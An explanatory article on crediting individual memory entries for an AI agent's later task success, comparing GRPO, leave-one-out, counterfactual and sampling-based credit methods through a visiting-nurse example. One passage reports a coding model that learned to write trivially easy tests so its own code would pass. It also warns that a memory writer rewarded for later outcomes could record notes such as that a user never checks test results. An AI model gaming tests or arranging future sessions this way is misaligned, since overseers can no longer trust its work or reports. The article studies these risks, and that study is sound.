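# Crediting individual memory entries for an AI agent's later task success

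## Agent memory and the problem of delayed credit

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling a tool, editing a file or sending a message. The model works from the text in its context window, which has a limited size and is cleared when a session (one bounded stretch of interaction) ends. So developers give the agent a memory bank, which stores short notes as separate memory entries and outlasts the session. The agent adds entries as it works and looks some of them up in later sessions.

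Most agents with memory decide what to write down by following instructions in a prompt. Since 2025, several groups have also trained models to write better entries by rewarding the writing when later tasks go well. But the reward is a single number, and by the time it arrives the agent may have made dozens or hundreds of writes. Deciding how much of the reward each write should get is a credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats it as the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models.

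### Writer, retriever and reader

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long-term memory system into three stages. A writer turns an interaction into changes to the memory bank. In a later session, a retriever selects the entries that seem relevant to the current question, and a reader uses them to answer or act. The reader sees only the retrieved entries, so even a strong reader cannot make up for one that the writer didn't store or the retriever didn't select. But storing everything uses more resources and makes the useful entries harder to find.

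An agent often has to decide what to store in memory before it knows what it will be asked. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an agent builds its memory bank before any questions arrive, then reuses the same bank for many of them.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a writer that can add, update or delete a memory entry, or do nothing. In one real dialogue, the memory bank already held an entry saying that a speaker named Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, and another saying that she found turtles peaceful. Joanna then mentioned being allergic to turtles and cockroaches. An untrained model treated this as a contradiction, deleted three entries and added one about turtles and cockroaches. The bank no longer recorded her fur allergy, which would have been needed to answer a later question about whether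 she could own a cat. The trained writer instead updated the two entries and kept the older facts, although it wrongly listed cockroaches as reptiles.

### A five-entry example

Real banks are too large to reason about by hand, so it helps to have a made-up one. An agent assists a visiting nurse. In session 1 the writer stores five entries:

| Entry | Text | Use in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is allergic to penicillin. | Allergy task |
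| 2 | No penicillin for this patient (allergy). | Allergy task, same fact as entry 1 |
| 3 | The clinic door code starts with 47. | Door task, first half |
| 4 | The clinic door code ends with 19. | Door task, second half |
| 5 | The nurse came by bus today. | None |

Session 2 brings two tasks. The agent has to check a new prescription against the patient's allergy, which is worth 0.6, and either allergy entry is enough for that. It also has to open the clinic door, which is worth 0.4 and needs both halves of the code. There are no partial marks. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic clean, that the retriever finds every entry that matters and the reader never slips. Then

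score = 0.6 × (1 if entry 1 or entry 2 is in the bank, else 0) + 0.4 × (1 if entries 3 and 4 are both in the bank, else 0)

and the full bank scores 1.0.

Entry 5 clearly deserves none of that credit. How much the other four deserve is less clear, because the allergy entries can substitute for each other and the door entries are useful only together.

### Training the writer from a later score

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is attractive for memory because nobody has to say which writes were right. Yan and colleagues considered it impractical to label every memory operation by hand, so they used the correctness of the answers as the training signal. In their training loop, the writer goes through a dialogue turn by turn, choosing an operation for each new piece of information. The retriever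 then fetches entries for a question, and a frozen reader answers it. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and the writer then receives a single update.

Memory-R1 needed only 152 training questions, all from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long, multi-session conversations. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 62.7 for correctness, as judged by another language model, against 45.7 for Mem0, the best of the untrained systems in the comparison. Part of that gap comes from the reader, which the researchers also trained, in a separate phase. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices scored 58.8, so the reward itself added less than the comparison with Mem0 suggests.

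*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trains only the writer and keeps the retriever and reader fixed, so any improvement has to come from a better memory bank. The writer, a 4-billion-parameter model, works through a long text in chunks, inserting, updating and deleting entries, and the reader then answers questions about the whole text. Every action in a run shares a reward for the proportion of questions answered correctly and the compactness of the final bank. Each action is also rewarded on whether the tool calls executed and whether a judging model found the new content valid for its type of memory. Training raised average performance on the validation tasks from 0.389 to 0.642. Without the content check, it reached 0.543. The shared score evidently taught the writer something, but it worked much better alongside this local signal. However, the content check tests only whether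 an entry is well made, not whether it later helps the reader answer a question.

Both systems can learn through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The central quantity is the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than some baseline. In principle the baseline is the score one would expect from that situation on average. GRPO estimates it cheaply: it runs the model several times from the same starting point and takes the mean score of the group. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so that the advantage of run $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

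$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that run more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

Take four attempts at session 1, all starting from an empty bank. Their mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.36.

| Run | Entries written | Score in session 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
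| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| D | 5 | 0.0 | −1.39 |

In run A, the remark about the bus gets the same +1.39 as the allergy. In run C, the writer recorded the door code perfectly, and those two entries accounted for the run's entire score. Training still discourages them because the writer left out the allergy in that run.

These errors average out with enough runs. Entry 5 appears in all four, so its credits sum to zero, while entry 1 ends with +1.67. But that result depended on a lucky spread of runs. If the bus remark had appeared only in run A, it would have received +1.39 with nothing to offset it, and only further runs could have corrected the error. The shared score is roughly correct on average but very noisy in any one group.

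### Why one score teaches so little

In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of the noise. Suppose a run contains $K$ memory decisions, and its score is the sum of their separate contributions plus a constant. Variation in the other contributions then obscures each decision's own, and the ratio of signal to noise falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The number of runs needed to reach a given precision therefore grows in proportion to $K$. In their setup $K$ averages about 37, so by this estimate a decision takes about 37 times as many runs to judge as it would alone. The estimate is only a guide to scale, because it assumes that contributions add up and do not vary together, and the door code already breaks the first assumption.

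Their experiments support this. After a writer had learned to copy a teacher, 28,000 runs of training on the outcome alone moved its accuracy on unseen LoCoMo dialogues from 62.5% to 63.4%, a gain about the size of the spread between random seeds. That looks much worse than the results of Memory-R1 and Mem-α, perhaps partly because copying the teacher had already produced the easy improvements.

When every run in a group gets the same score, the writer learns nothing from that group. If all four runs above had stored the allergy and only half of the door code, each would have scored 0.6 and every advantage would have been zero, even if one run had cluttered the bank and another hadn't. Jia and colleagues found that nearly half of their groups tied. Fei and colleagues note that all-or-nothing scoring makes ties more common, because a small group of runs can easily all pass or all fail.

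Many memory entries are never read. On LoCoMo, 74.6% of the entries in Jia and colleagues' banks never reached any point at which the system read from the bank. These entries could not have affected the score, yet under a shared reward each one receives the full advantage of its run. A long interaction may contain hundreds of useful facts but prompt only a handful of questions. *Mem-T* (2026), which trains a memory agent that writes over hundreds of steps, likewise starts from the premise that the quality of what the agent stores is irrelevant to most later queries. An unread entry isn't necessarily a bad one, since a patient's allergy is worth recording even if no prescription comes up for a year.

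Even when a question tests an entry, the result can be hard to interpret. A wrong answer may mean that the writer left the fact out, worded it badly or kept an outdated version, but the retriever may also have missed a good entry, or the reader may have misread it. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that when there are several sessions, a late failure can also come from damage inherited from an earlier session, or from a later update that overwrote something useful. They also raise a problem specific to GRPO, which compares runs as though they faced the same situation. Once two runs have written different entries, they enter the next session with different memory banks, so a run that writes well may still score lower because it started with a worse bank.

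Success is also ambiguous, because much of a bank's usefulness after a write may come from what it already contained (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026, *Learning What to Remember*). If entry 1 is already in the bank when the writer adds entry 2, the allergy task will succeed with or without entry 2.

A shared score can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues give every writing session in a run the same outcome reward, the average result over all the later questions, along with a term for valid tool calls. Reinforcement learning raised their agent's average score across 13 benchmarks from 59.7 to 75.9, ahead of Mem-α at 63.0, although the same model was also learning to answer the questions. They used 16 writing runs for each text and scored each resulting memory bank on several questions where the data allowed it. Newer systems still face the difficulty of assigning credit. *Uni-Mem* (October 2026)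 starts from the problem that the outcome reward arrives only after long sequences of tool calls, which makes it hard to tell which calls contributed.

### Paying each entry for its own effect

The natural fix is to credit each entry for its own contribution instead of crediting every write for the whole run. One can remove an entry and measure how far the score drops (leave-one-out credit), average its contribution over the different orders in which the entries could have arrived (its Shapley value), or track which entries the retriever fetched and the reader used. Any of these methods should avoid rewarding the writer for the bus remark.

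AI safety gives a second reason to care about how reward reaches the writer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed that a coding model under ordinary reinforcement learning could learn to write trivially easy tests in one step so that its code would pass them in the next. The paper's remedy includes myopic training, which rewards each action only for its immediate result, and the model trained this way did not learn to do this. A short reward horizon, meaning that only near-term outcomes can change an action's training signal, removes the incentive to learn such multi-step plans, including ones that no human overseer would recognise, but a model could still pursue them for other reasons.

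A memory writer is hard to reconcile with that idea. In the systems covered here, only the memory bank passes from one session to the next, so an agent in session 1 affects session 2 by writing entries. Rewarding the writer for later success trains it to influence later sessions in this way. An entry about a penicillin allergy raises a later score, but so might an entry noting that the user never checks the test results.

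Rewarding each entry only for its own effect still largely trains the writer to arrange later sessions, because that effect still happens in session 2. This kind of credit can seem more myopic because entry 3 is no longer rewarded for everything else that went well in the run. How far it trains the writer to arrange later sessions depends on what exactly "its own effect" means.

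## What is compared: removing an entry, undoing a write or replacing its text

An entry's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in some alternative case, so a credit method has to specify the alternative. One can remove the entry from the finished memory bank, go back to when it was written and rerun everything afterward without that write, or replace its text. These three comparisons can give the same entry quite different credit.

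### Three counterfactuals

Let $B_t$ be the memory bank after write $t$, let $B_T$ be the finished bank, and let $F(B)$ be the average score on the later tasks when the agent works from bank $B$. Suppose write $t$, denoted $w_t$, produced entry $e$.

The presence counterfactual is the later outcome if $e$ were missing from the finished bank, with everything else as it was. Subtracting it from the actual score gives

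$$C_{\text{presence}}(e) = F(B_T) - F(B_T \setminus \{e\})$$

The action counterfactual is the later outcome if write $t$ had never happened and everything after it ran again. Later writes may then come out differently, so the finished bank is itself uncertain and the formula needs averages:

$$C_{\text{action}}(t) = \mathbb{E}[F(B_T) \mid B_{t-1}, w_t] - \mathbb{E}[F(B_T) \mid B_{t-1}, \text{no write}]$$

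The replacement counterfactual is the later outcome if another text $e'$ stood in place of $e$:

$$C_{\text{replacement}}(e, e') = F(B_T) - F(B_T[e \to e'])$$

The result depends on the choice of $e'$, which could be an older version of the entry or something else the writer might have written. One can also make the swap when the entry is written and rerun what follows, which gives the action formula with $e'$ in place of "no write".

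To see them disagree, go back to the visiting nurse and suppose the agent makes three writes over two sessions.

- In session 1 the patient remembers getting a rash from some medicine. The writer stores a rash note: "Rash after a medicine. Ask which one."
- In session 2 the agent retrieves the rash note and asks. The patient says it was penicillin, and the writer stores a penicillin note: "The patient is allergic to penicillin."
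- Also in session 2, the nurse mentions the clinic's door code and the writer stores all four digits in a door note. The nurse repeats the code an hour later, but the bank already has it, so the writer does nothing.

Session 3 has the usual two tasks, the allergy task (worth 0.6) and the door task (worth 0.4), and the agent has no time to ask questions. It scores 1.0.

| Note | Presence credit | Action credit | Replacement credit | Replacement text |
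|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | "The patient worries about side effects." |
| Penicillin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | "No penicillin for this patient." |
| Door | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | "The clinic door has a code." |

By session 3 the rash note is useless, because the penicillin note covers everything in it. But without the rash note, the agent would never have asked the question that led to the penicillin note. Conversely, the agent needs the door note in session 3, but if the writer had skipped that note, it would have stored the code at the second mention. The penicillin note gets no replacement credit because the other wording works just as well.

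Replacing a note's text at the time it is written, then rerunning the later steps, raises the rash note's replacement credit to 0.6 and lowers the door note's to 0. So most of the disagreement here comes from whether the later steps are rerun, and less of it from the choice between deleting and replacing.

A writer that learned only from presence credit would have no reason to write the rash note. It might stop writing that note and then lose the penicillin note too.

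### Rerunning what came after

Deleting a record can be very different from never having had the information. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei et al., 2026) studied agents that have to forget something in the middle of a session, such as a home address the user no longer wants them to have. Deleting the memory record did not change the leak rate, which stayed between 0.86 and 1.00 across three sets of tasks, because the agent had already copied the information into its summaries and plans. When the researchers redacted the source text instead, the agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes, although it never printed the forbidden words. The difference between deleting information and never having had it should be smaller between sessions, when the live session's summaries and plans are gone, but anything the writer has merged into another entry survives.

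Their definition of "never observed" is close to the action counterfactual. They model the agent as a state that each new observation updates, $R_t = f(R_{t-1}, o_t)$. They remove the target from the observation at step $\tau$, where it first appeared, and rerun the updates from there. Everything before $\tau$ is the same in both histories and doesn't need recomputing. In the worst case, all the remaining $T - \tau + 1$ steps do, so the earliest information takes the most computation to test.

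However, Yao and colleagues keep all the other observations as they were. For the rash note, that would mean replaying session 2 with the patient's answer still in the log, even though nobody had asked the question. The writer would store the penicillin allergy anyway, so the rash note would get no credit. Measuring the note's real effect requires a patient who can respond to the new conversation, or at least a simulated one.

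This matters less for benchmarks such as LoCoMo, where the dialogue is fixed in advance, whatever the writer stores. An early entry can still change how the writer handles later information, for example by leading it to update an old entry instead of adding a new one.

Tang and colleagues avoid rerunning the writer altogether. Their system reads a long document in chunks and rewrites one short memory text after each chunk, while a fixed reader extracts information from the chunks. To judge rewrite $t$, they give the reader the memory from just before it and the memory from just after it, on the current chunk and every later one:

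$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} (F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j})$$

Here $F_{t,j}$ is the score on chunk $j$ with the memory as it stood after rewrite $t$, and $N$ is the number of chunks. The old memory stays frozen even for much later chunks, although the writer would have revised it several times by then.

On its own, $MG_t$ would miss the value of an early note that helped through a later rewrite, so the training signal for rewrite $t$ also includes the gains of all later rewrites. The sum equals the actual score from that point on, minus what the frozen old memory would have scored. The subtracted part doesn't depend on which rewrite the writer chose, so it leaves the average training update unchanged and can change only the variance. With an untrained writer, subtracting it cut the variance of the update by about 25% (95% interval 6% to 43%).

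### Frozen or repeated retrieval

After removing an entry, one can let the retriever choose again from the smaller bank, or one can keep the entries it originally chose and just take one out. Write $R(B, x)$ for the entries retrieved from bank $B$ for task $x$, and $s(x, E)$ for the score when the reader sees the set of entries $E$. Then

$$\text{frozen retrieval:} \quad s(x, R(B,x)) - s(x, R(B,x) \setminus \{e\})$$

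$$\text{repeated retrieval:} \quad s(x, R(B,x)) - s(x, R(B \setminus \{e\}, x))$$

The five-entry bank from session 1 has two allergy entries. If the retriever returns only the best match, it returns entry 1. Removing entry 1 under frozen retrieval leaves the reader with no entries, and the credit is 0.6. If retrieval is repeated after the removal, the retriever returns entry 2 instead and the credit is 0.

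The choice also affects whether an entry can get negative credit for displacing a more useful one. Suppose the retriever has room for two entries on the door task and returns the first half of the code and the remark about the bus, so the door stays shut. Removing the bus remark from the frozen set changes nothing, so its credit is 0. If the retriever runs again without the remark, it returns the second half of the code instead, the door opens, and the bus remark gets −0.4.

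Repeated retrieval is better for training a writer, because a future bank without that entry would also go through the retriever. Frozen retrieval serves the narrower purpose of testing whether the reader relied on a particular text. Tang and colleagues don't face this choice, because their reader always sees the whole memory.

### Matching the randomness

A reader that samples its answers will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail with the same entries. Suppose it gets a question right 90% of the time whether or not some entry is in the bank. Two independent runs, one with the entry and one without, would then give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the entry would appear to have caused a success or a failure even though it has no effect on the success rate.

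For their exact result, Yao and colleagues assume that the model decodes deterministically or that the source of randomness is fixed. Otherwise there is no single state to recover, and one can only expect similar behaviour on average. Fixing the random seed may not help much with memory, because removing an entry changes the prompt, and the outputs with and without the entry can diverge after a few words. Repeating each run and averaging is safer but takes more compute. Tang and colleagues take one sample for each pairing of memory and chunk, and so accept some noise in each comparison.

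### HiMPO: the new memory against the old one

In *HiMPO*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure how likely the correct answer is instead of sampling answers. They train a search agent that keeps a single running summary as its memory and rewrites it at each step. Because this memory has no separate entries or session boundaries, the counterfactual replaces the whole new summary with the old version.

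1. For each rewrite, the model computes the average log-probability per token of the correct final answer, once with the new memory $m_t$ and once with the old memory $m_{t-1}$. The question and the latest tool result stay the same. The difference is $\Delta_t = S(m_t) - S(m_{t-1})$.
2. The agent makes 16 attempts at each question. The method standardises $\Delta_t$ across the attempts at the same step, as GRPO does with rewards, which gives $\hat{\Delta}_t$. A rewrite that helped can still end up negative if the other attempts improved their memories more.
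3. A hindsight filter checks whether the new memory looks like something one would write if one knew the answer. The model sees the correct answer and computes how likely it would be to produce this memory text, relative to the other attempts. If that agrees in sign with $\hat{\Delta}_t$, the credit keeps more than half its size. If not, it shrinks, though never to zero.
4. In a run that succeeded, any negative memory credit becomes zero. Each rewrite's credit is then averaged with the smoothed credit of the next one, so that some of the value of a later rewrite flows back to those that prepared for it.
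5. Every token the model generated receives the run's ordinary shared advantage. The memory tokens receive the memory credit on top.

The first step is meant to stop tool errors from counting against the memory. If a search returns a wrong fact and the agent writes it down, the reader's context contains that fact with or without that write, because it is in the latest tool result. The two log-probabilities are therefore close, and the credit is near zero. But writing down a correct fact also earns little credit while the tool result is still in context, since the write becomes useful only once that result is gone. The backward averaging in step 4 has to make up for this.

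Yan and colleagues tested whether blame for a tool's error falls on the memory that recorded it. They replaced tool results with plausible but wrong ones and kept the memories that recorded them faithfully. On these memories, they compared HiMPO with MemPO, an earlier method that rewards a memory for how well it supports the answer without subtracting what the old memory already offered. HiMPO's credit was on average 0.42 times the size of MemPO's. This is partly because HiMPO gives smaller credits in general, and the ratio was 0.58 after correcting for each method's credit sizes on clean runs. When the researchers blanked out one memory, the largest change in credit was at the right step 68% of the time with HiMPO and 41% with MemPO.

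These figures cover only the extra memory credit. The memory tokens also receive the shared advantage, so a tool error that makes the whole run fail still penalizes a faithful memory.

A further experiment compares the credit with something much closer to an action counterfactual. In 250 runs, Yan and colleagues restored the memory from before a chosen rewrite and let the agent continue from there, with real searches. Undoing the rewrite with the highest credit lowered the final F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.030. Undoing a random rewrite lowered it by 0.011, and undoing the one with the lowest credit lowered it by 0.003. The drops are in the expected order, but only the first was clearly different from zero. The correlation between credit and effect was 0.16, compared with −0.08 for MemPO. The credit takes less computation than rerunning the agent, but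 it only weakly tracks what happens when the agent is rerun.

It was still enough to improve training. On Local Wiki Search, a set of tasks that each combine several questions, average F1 rose from 37.6 with MemPO to 40.2, and exact matches rose from 29.4% to 31.6%. In a separate ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model, the shared advantage alone gave 43.1% exact matches. Adding the comparison of old and new memory produced most of the further gain, raising exact matches to 47.3%. The hindsight filter then raised them to 48.1%, and the adjustments in step 4 to 49.8%.

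HiMPO makes that comparison only at the moment of the rewrite. Tang and colleagues trained a version of their own method that measured each rewrite's gain only on the current chunk, and it didn't reliably beat having no memory. The version that also measured the gain on later chunks did. Their task spreads evidence across distant passages, so one would expect a large difference there.

### Memory-R2: rerunning one session

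HiMPO's 16 attempts soon have different memories, so, like GRPO, it compares runs that no longer face the same situation. Memory-R2 addresses this by starting several attempts from the same memory bank. Its algorithm, LoGo-GRPO, combines a global reward with a local one. Both rewards score a bank by the F1 of a fixed answering model, which retrieves afresh from each bank, minus a penalty if the bank grows too large.

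For the global reward, the writer works through the whole conversation 16 times. The researchers score each finished bank and split the result by session, using the questions whose evidence lies in that session. If $\mathcal{M}_T^{(i)}$ is the final bank of run $i$ and $\mathcal{Q}_t$ the questions about session $t$, the reward for session $t$ is

$$r^{G}_{t,i} = R(\mathcal{M}_T^{(i)}, \mathcal{Q}_t, T)$$

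For the local reward, they pick about half of the sessions at random. They restore the bank that one of the runs had just before the chosen session, and run that session again four times. They then score each new bank immediately, before any later session can touch it:

$$r^{L}_{t,j} = R(\mathcal{M}_t^{(j)}, \mathcal{Q}_t, t)$$

The four reruns differ only in what the writer did in that session, so their scores are comparable. Comparing them gives a replacement counterfactual for the session's writes as a group, but all the writes a rerun makes in that session still share one advantage.

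The two rewards differ most in when they are measured. If session 1 records the allergy well and session 5 deletes it, the local reward for session 1 is high and the global one is low. Neither reward penalizes session 5 much for the deletion, because both of its rewards use only questions about session 5, and the lost evidence belongs to session 1. The prompt tells the writer never to drop a fact that nothing contradicts, but neither reward directly enforces this.

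Replacing LoGo-GRPO with standard GRPO lowered F1 from 49.67 to 46.62 and raised the share of required evidence missing from the bank from 6.7% to 10.2%. LoGo-GRPO's local reruns also give the model more examples to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. Increasing the number of sessions gradually mattered more than credit assignment, since training on 32 sessions from the start, instead of building up from 8 to 16 to 32, lowered F1 to 24.12.

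### Deleting a message or sampling another

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring credit by deletion. The paper studies teams of language models in which one model writes a message and others read it, for example a planner followed by a solver. Replacing the planner's message with an empty one puts the solver in a situation it practically never meets, since planners always write something. The solver's behavior in that situation may be a poor measure of how good the message was.

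They put a number on this. Take the contexts that the solver sees in normal running and those it sees after a deletion. If the solver reads the message word for word, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least

$$1 - \pi(\text{empty message} \mid h)$$

where $\pi$ is the planner's policy and $h$ is what it had read. A distance of 1 means that the two sets of contexts never overlap, and with a planner that always writes something the distance is 1. The resulting error in the score can be anywhere from zero up to a limit that depends on how much the solver's context matters, and running more trials doesn't shrink it.

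Their own method, C3, never deletes anything. It returns to the point just before a message, samples $n$ alternative messages from the same model, and runs the rest of the team to the end several times for each. The credit of message $j$ is its average score $\hat{Q}_j$ minus the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

Every context the solver sees now comes from a message the planner might really have sent. On a two-model team, ranking alternative messages using four continuations each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference built from 16 fresh continuations. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A model trained to predict the scores reached 0.29.

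Deletion still ranks the alternatives at a given point correctly because, as Chen and colleagues point out, its error is the same for all of them. As a baseline for training, it is also harmless on average because, like Tang and colleagues' frozen memory, it doesn't depend on which message the model chose. The error becomes a problem when comparing credit between different points in a run. Over 150 maths questions, the difference between normal running and deletion varied a good deal from one question to the next. Where the choice of message mattered most, the difference averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of cases ran from −0.08 to +0.19. Some of that spread is sampling noise.

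### How far this carries over to memory entries

A memory bank with one entry missing is usually less strange than a team whose planner produces no output, because writers often skip things and readers regularly receive lists of different lengths. If a writer would have stored nothing at a given point in half of its attempts, the lower bound on the distance falls from 1 to 0.5.

Some deletions leave odd memory banks. If a writer always stores both halves of a door code, deleting one half can leave "The clinic door code ends with 19" on its own, which the writer would never do. Similarly, an entry that begins "Apart from that allergy" makes no sense once the allergy entry is gone. Chen and colleagues' objection fully applies to such deletions.

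When Chen and colleagues delete a message in a team, they rerun everything downstream of the empty message, so the score after deletion doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Presence credit lacks this safeguard because it deletes an entry from a finished bank, where later entries were written with that entry in view. Removing the rash note, for example, leaves the penicillin note that it led to. The resulting error can differ between two texts the writer might have stored at the same point, and it can change which of them looks better.

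Sampling alternatives and rerunning would fix this if one can restore the situation. C3 is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. A memory bank is text and easy to save, as Memory-R2's reruns show, but the rest of the world is harder to restore. An agent can't return to the moment before it sent an email or talked to a patient, and Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for such cases.

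Credit is even harder to assign when more steps separate an entry from the outcome. To test how consistently C3 ranks alternatives for the first message in a chain, the researchers split the continuations into two halves and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.64 with two models in the chain, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the alternatives hardly differed in value any more, although the noise also grew somewhat. One reason they differed so little is that the first model in the longest chain only restates the problem. Still, alternatives to a note written in session 1 may also differ little in value when judged by results in session 10.

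With four alternatives and four continuations each, one memory decision also takes 16 reruns of everything after it. A run in the setup of Jia and colleagues has about 37 memory decisions, so it would need about 592 reruns. Even with these reruns, the standard deviation of each credit is about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 if success and failure are equally likely. Deleting an entry from the finished bank requires repeating only the later tasks.

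## Leave-one-out credit

Leave-one-out credit measures presence credit for one entry at a time by deleting the entry from the finished bank, repeating the later tasks and recording how far the score falls.

The reruns are hard to avoid because an agent that succeeds with an entry in view might have succeeded without it, a point *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) makes about stored skills. A longer record of successes and failures may not help. Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that if the retriever always returns the same number of entries, no record, however long, determines the value of any entry.

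### Credits for the five entries

In the nurse example, the full bank scores 1.0 and an empty bank scores 0.

| Entry | Score without it | Leave-one-out credit | Score with this entry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (allergy) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 (allergy, same fact) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 (first half of door code) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 (second half of door code) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 (bus) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

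The two allergy entries get no credit because the agent still succeeds at the allergy task when only one of them is removed. The leave-one-out credits sum to 0.8, although the bank raised the score by 1.0. No entry gets credit for the allergy task's 0.6, while the door task's 0.4 is counted twice because the agent fails that task if either half of the code is removed. The sum can also be too high. If the writer had put each of the four digits in its own entry, the credits would have summed to 1.6.

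Each zero in the table is correct when only that entry is deleted. Removing entry 1 alone, for example, does not lower the score. But it is a mistake to act on several zeros at once, because deleting entries 1, 2 and 5 together would lower the score to 0.4. Leave-one-out credit can miss harmful entries in the same way. *MeClear* (2026) proves that when several entries repeat the same damaging advice, each one gets zero credit.

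Deleting all the copies together avoids this problem. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives an example from a simulated world where agents build towers out of blocks. One agent had noted in its memory files that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. The researchers erased every mention of the trick and ran the agent five times, for an hour each. It built an average of two towers instead of six, and the initial blocks are only enough for two. Its scores on three other goals did not change. This method only works if one already knows which passages repeat the same fact.

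Entries can also score zero for reasons other than duplication. If session 2 had included no door task, both halves of the code would have scored zero too. The retriever may never return an entry, or the reader may fail the task with or without it. A zero therefore shows only that deleting the entry made no difference on these tasks with this reader, unless someone built each question to depend on a single entry.

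### Testing each entry alone

One can also start from an empty context and add a single entry. With $F$ again standing for the average score on the later tasks, the entry's credit is then

$$C_{\text{alone}}(e) = F(\{e\}) - F(\varnothing)$$

The empty bank scores 0, so these credits equal the values in the last column of the table: 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Both allergy entries now get full credit for the same fact, and the door entries get none because half of the code is not enough to open the door.

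Running both tests would identify all four useful entries in this bank, but it can miss useful entries in other banks. Suppose the writer stores each half of the door code twice. Removing any one of those four entries doesn't change the result, and neither does supplying any one of them alone, so both tests give all four a score of zero. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on individual steps of written instructions for agents and got many tied scores from each.

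*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the test with an empty context to decide which entries a model should read. Its method, Causal Memory Intervention, has the model answer the question with no memory, with one candidate entry alone, and with a perturbed version of that entry. It keeps the entry if the model answers better with it than with no memory and the perturbed version does no better. On 87 questions adapted from LoCoMo, useful entries raised the score by an average of 0.307, while irrelevant entries lowered it by 0.009 and planted harmful entries lowered it by 0.033.

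That is only weak independent support for crediting entries by intervention. To decide which entries to keep, the method scores the trial answers against the correct answer, which an agent in use wouldn't have. It also uses labels that mark entries as harmful, so it is unsurprising that it never selected one. Even with this help, it scored 0.846, against 0.845 and 0.839 for the two nearest alternatives, which is no real difference on 87 questions. The benchmark also has only 89 useful entries for its 87 questions, so hardly any question can need two entries together, which is the case where testing entries one at a time goes wrong.

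### BEAM: turning deletions into beliefs

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) uses leave-one-out credit in a system called BEAM. BEAM's memory entries are short lessons that a language model draws from earlier attempts at maths, science and coding problems. BEAM trains a separate estimator to predict how useful an existing entry will be for the current task, and uses the predictions to choose what the agent reads. It doesn't train the language model to write better lessons.

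For each task, BEAM goes through four steps:

1. The retriever finds six candidate entries. BEAM ranks them by a mixture of similarity to the task and estimated usefulness, and gives the agent at most three.
2. The agent attempts the task and scores $R$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. BEAM reruns the task once for each of the $K$ entries the agent read, leaving that entry out. If the run without entry $i$ scores $R^{-i}$, the entry's credit is $A_i = R - R^{-i}$, which can be 1, 0 or −1.
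4. BEAM converts the results into a target between 0 and 1 for each entry and trains the estimator towards it.

BEAM uses frozen retrieval, so it does not penalize an entry for crowding out a better one. The reruns use the correct answer, but they happen only after the agent has finished the task and affect only later tasks.

The target combines the entry's own credit with how well the agent did whenever the entry was present:

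$$y_i = \lambda \, \frac{1 + A_i}{2} + (1 - \lambda) \, \frac{R + \bar{R}_i}{2}$$

Here $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of the reruns that kept entry $i$ and left out a different entry, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

In a hypothetical run of the nurse's allergy task with $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent reads entries 1, 3 and 5 and succeeds. It fails only in the rerun without entry 1.

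- For entry 1, $A_1 = 1$. Both reruns that kept it succeeded, so $\bar{R}_1 = 1$ and the target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
- For entry 5, $A_5 = 0$. One of the reruns that kept it failed and the other succeeded, so $\bar{R}_5 = 0.5$ and the target is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. Entry 3 gets the same.

If entry 2, the duplicate allergy entry, replaces entry 3, every rerun succeeds, so all three credits are zero and all three targets are 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The formula no longer makes the allergy entries look worthless, but it gives the remark about the bus the same target. This is because its second term is the shared reward at half weight, which goes to every entry present when the task succeeds.

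The estimator outputs its prediction as a Beta distribution, which uses two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to describe uncertainty about a probability. These act like counts of evidence for and against, and the mean is $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. With no evidence, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely. One success in one trial would give Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Ninety-seven successes in 100 trials would give Beta(98, 4), with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

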